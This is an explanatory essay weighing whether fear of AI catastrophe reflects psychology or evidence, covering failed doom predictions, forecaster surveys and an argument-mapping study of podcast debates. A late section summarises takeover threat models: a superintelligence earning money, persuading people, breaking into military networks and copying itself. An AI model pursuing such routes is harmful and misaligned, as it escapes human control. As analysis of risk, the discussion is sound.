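If nothing has happened by January 2028, that would be only weak evidence against the danger from AI. To use invented figures, someone might think there is a 60% chance that AI is heading for disaster and, if it is, a one in five chance that this will be unmistakable by then. If nothing has happened by that date, they should lower their 60% to about 55%. Another commenter pointed out that even this small change would mostly concern timing, because a delay in AI's arrival is little evidence of how it will behave when it arrives.

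Smith wondered whether *AI 2027* had used an early date to frighten readers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, replied that he had honestly thought things would happen that soon. He now put the chance at 50% by the end of 2028, and his forecast had moved about a year later over the previous year. Someone joked that everything was fine, since a date that recedes by a year every year never comes. This fits Smith's Shepard tone exactly. Still, Kokotajlo had publicly moved his forecast later, and he described the change as a relief after 2020 to 2024, when it kept getting earlier. We wouldn't expect that from someone who needed the end to be near.

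By December 2026 Smith's condition largely no longer applied, because the situation didn't feel basically as it had in June 2025. An OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, AI agents had broken into real websites, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked for ways to slow their own industry down. One of Smith's commenters had expected 2028 to look mostly like 2025, and another thought that language models would stall before 2028 if they hadn't already. A third had promised to lower their confidence that current methods could lead to superintelligence from 80% to 70% if no AI had produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027, but the Navier–Stokes proof came months before that deadline.

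Smith also described the condition as a 2028 with more evidence of "increasing direness than of actual manifest doom". This version will almost certainly be met, but it would be met in any year when people are alive to hold the review, including the last year before a disaster.

Other commenters thought 2032 or 2034 would be a better date, because companies probably can't keep adding computing power at the current rate much beyond 2030. Smith replied that a belief nobody can check for a decade starts to sound like astrology, and that ten years is a long time to leave people frightened for nothing. His objection is a good reason to look for tests that don't require waiting.

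### Measuring the fear

A commenter under *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested comparing the topics that excite people with the ones that are useful. The commenter thought forecasts of when AI will arrive are exciting but matter less to the outcome than their popularity suggests, while interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is much less emotional and more useful. If people spend far more time on forecasts than they should, that supports Smith's view. The commenter also thought AI safety had two groups, one driven by emotion and one by strategy, and guessed that the emotional group was larger. But the guess depends on a judgement about what is useful, and people may have practical reasons to care about dates, such as deciding whether to save for a pension.

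Another commenter proposed measuring mood directly, with a standard questionnaire or heart-rate data from a smartwatch. Researchers could see whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of the danger, and whether those who take up exercise or meditation become less convinced. The second comparison is more useful, because anyone would feel worse after learning that they might soon die. An even better test would offer an effective anxiety treatment to a randomly chosen half of a group of worried people, and later ask the whole group how likely extinction is. If the treated half were calmer but gave the same estimates as the others, fear wasn't keeping their estimates high.

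Surveys of attitudes to AI have looked at related questions. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), each participant judged 15 of 71 short scenarios about what AI might do. The researchers also asked about personality, including people's confidence that they can handle challenges and, in a single question, their willingness to take risks. They expected cautious people to see AI more as a threat to jobs, privacy or human control. But caution is different from trauma, and cautious people may give a danger more weight without thinking it more likely.

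The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) bears on a different explanation, that experts disagree because they know different things. It asked AI experts how far they agreed with statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" and how familiar they were with the main concepts of AI safety, then looked for correlations. A fair test of Smith's theory would need this kind of information as well as a measure of anxiety.

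His father's version, in which the hidden fear is of death, resembles terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from the knowledge that they will die by clinging to their culture's values. Psychologists usually test this by asking some volunteers to write about their own death and others to write about something like dental pain, then checking which group defends its values more strongly. The early results were striking, but later attempts to repeat them have often failed. Even the original findings were about people holding on to beliefs they already had, not about people mistaking a modest danger for a threat of extinction.

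Anna Salamon, another of CFAR's founders, has described talking to a few hundred people who were starting to take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. Some could no longer enjoy a day at the beach with friends, or agonised over whether they could justify buying hot cocoa. She guessed that the change was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Her account is some evidence that the distress followed the belief, although an unhappy infancy could still have made some people more susceptible to it.

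Once people are frightened, however, fear can push their estimates up. The head of an American group that campaigns to pause AI development has described this happening to her. In 2023 she put the chance of the worst outcomes between 20% and 40%. Later it felt more like 60%, partly because of real events but mainly, she thought, because she had felt scared and powerless every day in between. This is about the best evidence for Smith's rising alarm, and it comes from someone with no wish to discredit the concern. She also thinks a 5% chance of catastrophe would justify a pause, so correcting her estimate wouldn't change what she campaigns for.

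### What fear has done to the community

Smith thinks the people around LessWrong have spent about twenty years trying to frighten others into giving money, joining in or frightening more people. He grants that this would make sense if everyone were trapped in a burning house. But if the house is sinking into quicksand over several decades, he argues, people who can't stop it will still die, and they will be exhausted and scared as well.

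Burnout is the most believable of the harms, and several people who rejected the trauma theory mentioned having experienced it. Its cause is less clear. In the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one man said that he had worked as hard as he could since about 2015, sometimes 70 hours a week, and would do much the same if he thought the deadline was 15 years further off. Another commenter thought that burnout comes from effort that never seems to pay off, not from long hours. Smith similarly remarked that people burn out when a problem feels dire and nothing they do helps. If they are right, a few successes might help more than a calmer tone.

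Smith also blames fear for a loss of ordinary decency. He says he has seen people argue that the ends justify the means, mislead others about what a project was for, and dismiss outsiders as "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. He adds that he hasn't always behaved well himself. A reader doubted that respected members of the community talk about "NPCs", and Smith said he had heard it most about ten years earlier. His testimony is some evidence because he was there, but he doesn't compare frightened people with calm ones who were equally sure of the danger. A calm person who takes Bostrom's calculation about a billion-year future seriously may also conclude, from the arithmetic alone, that the ends justify the means.

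The most serious charge is that fear of AI has sped up its development. Smith thinks CFAR's main effect on the field was arguably to help inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. He offers no evidence for CFAR's part in this, but the broader pattern is well known. Musk has often said he helped found OpenAI because he didn't trust Google with the technology. Some of OpenAI's staff later left, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic. DeepMind found its first investor through Yudkowsky.

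It is less clear that fear was the reason. Suppose a rival company working alone has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, while your more careful company would have a 10% chance. If you join the race and each company is equally likely to win, the average risk falls to 15%. Joining therefore reduces the risk if the hurry caused by competition adds less than five percentage points. A calm founder could still get this calculation wrong by overestimating their own carefulness or underestimating the effect of hurrying.

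One reader of Smith's first post found it suspicious that the people most scared of building AGI are also the most scared of not building it. Another suggested an innocent explanation. During the Second World War, much the same people may have thought an atomic bomb both vital to build and terribly dangerous, because they were the ones who understood how powerful it would be.

Smith also worries that most people will round a 10% chance of catastrophe to either zero or certainty. If so, publicizing a frightening scenario would lead people who had ignored the danger to expect it by the predicted date, and they would stop listening when it didn't happen. He gives no data for this, but it seems plausible, since some people take "a 30% chance of rain" as a promise of rain.

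Smith would like people to spend more time on the future they want, and this advice doesn't depend on what happened in their infancy. If a toddler is about to put a toxic marker pen in its mouth, he says, it is easier to hand over a colourful whisk than to take the pen away. When he joined in 2011, people hoped to make the whole of humanity saner. Now he hears them ask whether it is ethical to have children, or whether there is any point in saving for retirement. Habryka, who thought the 2028 test was a terrible one, and several other critics agreed about the value of picturing a good future.

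### When alarm is the right response

A commenter who had taken Covid seriously early on remembered a woman telling them that they looked well and would be healthier if they thought about the virus less. Her advice might have eased their stress, but it would have done nothing about the virus. The commenter also thought that asking for the year in which AI becomes dangerous is as unfair as it would have been to demand the exact week in which Covid would strike.

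Smith made the related point that a person having a panic attack in a burning building will struggle to get out, and good arguments that the building is on fire won't help. That is true, but a person who feels no alarm may not leave either. Alarm gets people to drop what they are doing and look at a danger, but it is much less useful as a way of living for twenty years. This is why Smith's complaint about the length of the emergency is stronger than his theory of where the fear comes from.

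People can also misjudge the danger of AI when they are calm. Yudkowsky was not worried in 1998, when he was still planning a machine that he later concluded would have killed everyone, and it would have been better if he had been more frightened.

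## Do earlier failed predictions of doom discredit this one?

People have been predicting the end of the world for at least two thousand years, and so far they have all been wrong. Many critics think this is reason enough to discount warnings about AI. They argue that humans habitually expect doom and would have predicted it from AI whether or not AI was dangerous. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. Unlike Smith's theory, this argument doesn't depend on what happened in anyone's infancy. It relies only on a long list of failed predictions, which critics often start with Paul Ehrlich's.

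### The famines that didn't come

Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist who specialised in butterflies. *The Population Bomb*, which he wrote with his wife Anne in 1968, opens with the claim that the battle to feed humanity is over. The Ehrlichs expected hundreds of millions of people to starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Paul Ehrlich also said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. According to Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, these forecasts sounded at least plausible at the time, and older scientists had given similar warnings.

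When Ehrlich died in March 2026, Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) compared his forecasts with what happened. The world's population grew from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion, but the death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people to 8. Farmers now produce over a third more calories per person than in the 1960s. Reason puts undernourishment in developing countries at 37% around 1970 and 8.2% in 2024.

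Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) opens with the line "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", then reveals that it is Ehrlich's, not Yudkowsky's. Pessimists Archive thinks both men are fatalists too invested in their positions to question them, and that humans evolved over millions of years to see doom where there is none. It also repeats a question from Stewart Brand, who once supported Ehrlich: how many years does the world have to go on not ending before you admit that your reason for expecting the end was wrong?

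Yudkowsky's own failed predictions are better evidence about his judgement than Ehrlich's are. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Someone who has been that wrong deserves less trust when he has a hunch about the next danger. But Shariatmadari adds that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right, and that the rest of us have every incentive to disbelieve him.

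The reason Ehrlich was wrong also matters. Food production outran population because people bred better crops and farmed more efficiently. The economist Julian Simon thought the same would happen with resources in general, because when something runs short its price rises, and people look for more of it or find a substitute. This process works well for dangers that grow slowly and show up in prices. It is less reassuring about AI, where the danger would come from ingenuity itself and no price rises when a system has the wrong goals.

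### Population control

The strongest part of the comparison is that fear of overpopulation did a lot of harm. In the opening pages of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), in *Nature*, says the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and that Ehrlich never expressed regret. Demsas (2026) writes in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that Ehrlich wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help with a coercive sterilisation campaign in India.

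Pessimists Archive compares this to Yudkowsky's proposal that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. The parallel supports the practical claim that fear makes people act badly. It has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since forced sterilisation would have been a terrible policy even if the predicted famines had happened.

The obituary also credits the book with making contraception more widely available, which was worth doing whether or not there were too many people. Someone unsure about AI could judge each proposed precaution the same way, by asking how much we would regret it if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Requiring companies to test their models would waste some money, whereas bombing a data centre could kill people and start a war.

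### The bet

In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the basket's inflation-adjusted price was above $1,000 after ten years, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price was below. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The basket had lost more than half its value, although the world's population had grown by over 800 million.

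People still cite the result as proof that worries about scarcity are foolish. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) checked how the same bet would have turned out in other years, using the prices of the same five metals over the 98 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the time, with an average return of 10.5%. The decade he actually bet on was one of the 15 worst for him.

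That doesn't vindicate Ehrlich either. Most of the 98 periods overlap, so the bets are far from independent. The period starting in 1980 shares nine of its ten years with the one starting in 1981, so the data contain only about ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues mention an earlier study that used separate decades and found that Simon would have won five bets out of ten, close to a coin toss, as well as a single bet over the whole century. Metal prices also depend on cartels, recessions and speculation, and they are very weak evidence about famine.

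A second set of bets, which never took place, may be more instructive. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet that 15 trends would get worse, with more carbon dioxide in the air, for example, and less cropland per person. Simon refused, saying it was like being asked to bet on the condition of the running track when he had predicted faster athletes. *Truth Serum*, by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, reports a later analysis by three researchers, which found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the 15 bets and Simon one, with three unclear. But Simon had named direct measures of welfare he would have bet on, such as life expectancy and food supply, and he would have won on all of those except skin cancer.

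Ehrlich predicted a trend correctly but was badly wrong about what it would do to people. Similarly, people who said years ago that AI would become very capable have a good record on that trend, but this doesn't count as a success for the prediction that AI will kill everyone.

### Prophets and machines

Other critics compare the concern with religion. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) cites a list of more than 200 public predictions of the end of the world, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. Thelot argues that such prophecies follow a pattern. The world is in a bad state, a prophet gives a warning, and a time of suffering leads to a crisis that threatens humanity's survival. Then someone or something intervenes, and utopia follows. In Thelot's version for AI, superintelligence is the Antichrist and the researcher who works out how to control it is the saviour.

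Geraci, who did most to develop the comparison with apocalyptic religion, was writing mainly about hope. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) found that popular books on robotics and AI share three features with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the belief that humans will live there in purified bodies. This describes people who hope to upload their minds into computers well, but not people who expect everyone to die and nothing good to follow. His remark in *Engineering Prophecies* that prophetic books "don't have much track record at producing apocalyptic outcomes" is about the idea that immortal robots will succeed us in a glorious age.

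Thelot therefore has to take the last stage of the pattern, utopia, from the optimists. This is partly fair, because Yudkowsky has long believed that a superintelligence with the right goals could make the future wonderful. But the pattern also fits real dangers. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do sometimes hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of one by crashing a spacecraft into it. We can't tell which dangers are real from their resemblance to the pattern, just as we can't from their resemblance to science fiction plots. Thelot nevertheless concludes from the similarities that the warnings should matter less to policymakers.

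### Technological doom since 1918

Earlier fears of technology are a closer comparison. Ben Landau-Taylor describes a series of them in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). After the First World War, politicians and writers across the West expected the next war to destroy civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation. After 1945 people feared that nuclear explosions would end the world, then that radioactive fallout would, and from the 1980s that smoke from burning cities would block the sun. At various times people also feared catastrophe from overpopulation, the exhaustion of minerals, pollution and global warming.

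Landau-Taylor thinks these fears follow a common pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then use much looser arguments to describe it vividly as happening within a decade or two. They state their caveats carefully, but activists and journalists drop them. After twenty or thirty years without the catastrophe, the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. He sees the same leap from possible to imminent in the case for doom from AI.

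Landau-Taylor's warning about dates is fair, but his history counts against the idea that fear of technological doom is an ancient habit. He finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution, or even in the late nineteenth century, when trains and electric light were changing daily life. The fear appeared soon after machine guns and artillery had killed millions of people. If evolution had made us see technological doom everywhere, the fear should have appeared earlier. The timing suggests that people were responding to evidence, even if they overreacted, and Landau-Taylor accepts that technology's power to destroy has kept growing since.

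He also says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which we should evaluate separately from the trend. He doesn't think the technology of 2026 is especially close to destroying civilisation, but that is a judgement about the technology, and the outcomes of earlier predictions can't show whether it is right.

### Which past cases count?

Forecasters can estimate the chances of a new case from a set of past cases, called its reference class. For AI, the estimate depends largely on which class they choose.

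If something has happened s times in n trials, and you know nothing else, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that it happens next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For 200 dated predictions of the end of the world, all wrong, that gives a chance of 1/202, or about 0.5%, that the next one is right. A contributor to *Memetic Judo #1*, a collection of replies to the "doomsday prophet" charge, proposes a different comparison class, warnings that many of the relevant experts supported. Of the four he lists, he counts overpopulation as a false alarm, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people have so far averted or reduced.

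| Past cases | Real danger | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions of the end, mostly religious | 0 of 200 | 0.5% |
| Warnings with wide expert support | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Both together | 3 of 204 | 1.9% |

None of these numbers is a sensible estimate of the danger from AI. The contributor wrote his list from memory, and a danger can be real without threatening everyone's life. Combining the classes doesn't help, because the result then depends mostly on how many failed prophets someone has recorded.

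It is also hard to decide what counts as a failure. Lewis lists as a false alarm a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time, because Covid-19 killed only 7 million in three years. But that is the official count, and the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million extra deaths in the first two years alone. The 2019 prediction was much closer to the truth than a prediction of no pandemic would have been. Lewis also grants that nuclear war posed a real existential threat, so at least one of the great fears of the past was justified.

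Landau-Taylor counts pollution as an apocalypse that never arrived, but he says wealthy countries forced industry to clean up in the 1970s. Shariatmadari mentions Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Programmers had spent years correcting the software. People disagree about how bad the failures would have been without that work, but a disaster that people worked to prevent shouldn't count as a simple false alarm.

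Alexander complains on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that critics usually look for failed predictions. In reply to someone who had pointed out that people once worried about coffee, he lists dangers that people took too lightly until they had done great harm, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. To use past panics as evidence against concern about AI, he says, a critic would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and nobody has. He admits that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell, for example, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, but that one mistake is no better as evidence than the worry about coffee.

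A better study could choose its cases by a fixed rule, for example by taking every warning of mass death that a leading scientific journal printed between 1900 and 2000. People who didn't know the study's purpose could then judge which dangers were real and which ones people had averted.

### Nobody would be left to record it

*Memetic Judo #1* also points out that a prediction of extinction can come true only once, and that nobody would be left to record it. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each face ten dangers, each with a 5% chance of wiping them out. About 599 would survive all ten. Historians in each surviving civilisation would record ten warnings and no extinctions, just as they would if the dangers had been imaginary.

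Philosophers disagree about whether our survival is evidence in such cases. If it is, someone who began by thinking the two kinds of world equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance that we live in the dangerous kind. But even though every earlier prediction failed, the change should be modest, from 50% to about 37%.

Smaller catastrophes leave survivors to record them, so we can check past predictions of them. Baldwin was wrong that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, but that war killed about 7% of Europe's people. Anyone who had dismissed him as an alarmist would have been more badly mistaken than anyone who believed him. However, no technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity. If dangerous technologies were common, we would expect to have seen disasters of that size before one that killed everybody, so their absence is the critics' best historical evidence.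 This evidence is weaker against people who expect an AI takeover to succeed at the first serious attempt, because they think there may be no medium-sized disaster beforehand.

### What would change their minds?

The record of failed predictions justifies a low starting probability. Someone who knows only that clever people expect a new technology to end the world should probably put the chance at a few per cent at most, and then look at the arguments. It is also fair for a critic to ask people who worry about extinction from AI what would change their minds.

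*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for offering parables instead of a theory that data could refute. (The three have some interest in the matter, since they say critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.) Pessimists Archive asks for the latest date by which Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong, and predicts that he will never give one. Landau-Taylor reports that Yudkowsky rejects all attempts to forecast when superhuman AI will arrive.

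The lack of a date is frustrating, but it isn't necessarily an evasion. Yudkowsky has compared people fighting a superintelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against a leading program. You can be sure who will win without knowing on which move. Pessimists Archive replies that chess is a poor model for the real world because it has fixed rules and a computer can practise it millions of times. That is a better objection than the missing date, because it concerns whether superior intelligence would be enough to win. Still, a forecast with no date leaves Brand's question unanswered, whereas we know Ehrlich was wrong because he named the 1970s.

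Others who are concerned have given dates. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely single year for human-level AI, and its forecasters published median estimates between 2028 and 2032. Hinton said in 2023 that machines smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, so nobody can call that forecast a failure before 2043. Like Smith's test in 2028, these dates mostly concern when such AI will arrive, not whether it will be deadly. It would be more useful for people who are concerned to say in advance which results from experiments on AI systems would make them less worried.

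Yudkowsky has come close to naming a date himself. Pessimists Archive quotes him as giving children conceived in 2022 "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Those children will turn five in 2027 or 2028, but their survival wouldn't prove him wrong, because he said they had a fair chance of it. His bet with Caplan is more definite. In 2017 Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. That is an interest rate of about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone with no fear of AI might have taken the same deal just to borrow money at a slightly high rate.

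## What do the two sides disagree about once motives are set aside?

Caplan and Yudkowsky could make their bet without agreeing about anyone's motives, because they only needed a question they answered differently. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for such questions across the whole public debate.

### Taking the arguments apart

They analyzed almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The episodes are long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and technology executives. Two language models separately identified each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. A third model compared the two versions and settled on a final one. Two doctoral students later checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

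The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. For those pairs, the models searched for premises that contradicted each other, and classified a contradiction as a root if it would remain even after the speakers settled the others.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
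|---|---|---|
| Present or past facts | 39% | 19% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Cause and effect | 29% | 40% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |
| Definitions | 5% | 4% |

The guests talked about facts more than anything else but rarely disagreed about them. They disagreed about what will happen and what causes what. The method can detect disagreements about values, which made up 30% of the root disagreements in the podcast's debate about AI companions.

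LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both think human extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, starting with machines about as smart as a cat, so that engineers can add guardrails as it develops. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves, and compares making one permanently safe to having the most complex program ever written run for a century without a single bug. The models found seven contradictions between the two men, and four of them depended on this one. The other two underlying disagreements were whether good AI systems could defeat a rogue one, and whether our record of finding countermeasures to new technology is any help against a disaster that allows no second attempt.

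Psychological explanations were rare. Of the 101 optimistic chains of reasoning in the paper's catalogue, two attributed the fear to robot fiction and culture, one attributed it to the status anxiety of clever men, and one compared talk of doom to a new religion. Pessimists explained their opponents slightly more often, citing complacency, self-censorship or denial in six of 115 chains. Four of the pessimistic chains follow the plot of *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*, which gives a little support to critics who suspect the influence of films. The most common pessimistic argument, with 14 chains, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would push humanity aside. The most common optimistic argument, with 10, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence any time soon.

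People may be more polite in a three-hour interview than elsewhere. Andrew Ng, for example, was a guest on the podcast, but his Halloween letter is mostly about motives. Koçak and colleagues also point out that the reasons people give aloud may differ from those that convinced them. Their study therefore can't rule out that fear plays a part, but it shows that the two sides have plenty to argue about without mentioning fear.

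### What do forecasters say?

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a project that brought together 22 people from the two sides to try to settle their differences. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

The participants spent months looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved far towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity in that time by causing extinction, a large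 fall in population or widespread misery.

All this happened before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer figures from a survey the institute ran between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. Forecasters answered once for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and once for a world where it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. The median answers from AI experts were as follows.

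| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who thinks the slow and rapid scenarios equally likely should put the risk by 2100 at about 6%. Being certain of rapid progress rather than slow progress multiplies the risk by five, so the pace of progress matters a great deal. It can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because the two groups in 2024 differed by a factor of more than 160. The newer question also covers disasters that most people would survive, so these experts presumably think extinction is less likely than the table suggests.

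Superforecasters think AI will probably cause serious harm. Their median forecast was a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts said 62%, and the general public said 35%.

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023 and had 2,778 respondents. One question asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question before the event started. People who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample.

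The survey of researchers may have a milder form of the same problem. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was one of about 20,000 people invited. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the existential-risk view for granted. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they worded the question in four ways and got a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. That is a good answer about wording, but it doesn't address the possibility that other sceptics also declined. Only about one in seven of those invited replied.

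Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't settle whom to believe either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted various risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

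### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* discusses how the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. That July, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the case more fully in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. The four, a Google vice-president and three university professors, argued that attention is finite. A government passes only so many laws a year, and an academic can study only so many problems.

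The critics objected to calling extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though they didn't want research on it to stop. They thought some measures against extinction could do direct harm. For example, a ban on publishing the inner workings of AI models might help contain a rogue system, but it would also make models harder for outsiders to inspect and could protect monopolies.

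This is a practical claim about which problems to address first, and it could be right whether or not AI is dangerous.

Swoboda and colleagues examined each step of the objection and found little evidence for it. If talk of extinction distracted politicians, they might neglect everyday harms, but in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed SB-1047, the bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Companies also still care about ordinary embarrassments. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and Google took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention to one danger must reduce attention to another. They accept some trade-offs, since cleaning biased material out of training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

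A few examples from California and Google can't establish much about the world, and one of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide better evidence in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described the harm it does now or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them much more.

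*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, written by someone who is worried about extinction, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement (2025) that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her caution is justified, because the experiments measured what ordinary people worry about after reading headlines, and a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can debate two bills. The distraction claim looks wrong about public concern, but nobody has tested it properly for laws and research grants, where one project can displace another.

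### Would people have chances to step in?

Richards and colleagues also argued that people would have several chances to stop a machine before it could wipe us out. They started with biology, where one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and intelligence doesn't decide the outcome. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants probably helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

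None of the three routes was open to AI in 2023. AI systems didn't compete with us for resources, because we supplied their electricity and chips. A superintelligence that understood this would want to keep us alive, much as we want to keep the plants that produce our oxygen. It could do without us only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and people could halt that automation at any stage. It also couldn't use weapons of mass destruction unless somebody first connected them to it.

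Other critics have made the point more briefly. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

Swoboda and colleagues find most of these checkpoints unconvincing because they come after the superintelligence exists. By then, they argue, it could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and leave copies of itself in many places. The decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but stopping there would require people to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and rivals to agree to stop too. No leading company joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

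Their reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A machine can be far more persuasive than any human and still fail to persuade a particular guard, and breaking into a network won't make a chip factory run itself. Richards and colleagues have the stronger argument for now about AI's physical dependence on people. But companies will probably automate mines and factories one at a time, for ordinary commercial reasons, and no single step will look like the one that makes people dispensable.

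Having many checkpoints can also make people feel safer than they are. If people stop the danger nine times out of ten at each of five independent checkpoints, it gets past all of them once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that competition leads everyone to ignore every warning, the danger gets through at least 5% of the time, and adding more checkpoints won't lower that minimum.

Governments can act quickly when they want to. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but only after their release. In the institute's survey that spring, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030.

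Swoboda and colleagues consider a related argument from human frailty, that AI is dangerous only in combination with human carelessness, greed or malice. Since we should be tackling those anyway, the argument goes, we needn't devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence. A similar argument was popular on the podcast, where eight chains of reasoning led to the conclusion that the risk is human misuse and not the machine.

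They think the argument is either wrong or empty. Several research teams could each behave responsibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combines their results. A defender can say that combining them was careless, but then every technological accident counts as human frailty, and the advice to reduce frailty is too vague to act on. We may need to study the extreme scenarios to work out which kinds of carelessness matter most. They add that Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one of these leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, which is a bad sign for our ability to manage the problem.

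### Can anyone test the case for doom?

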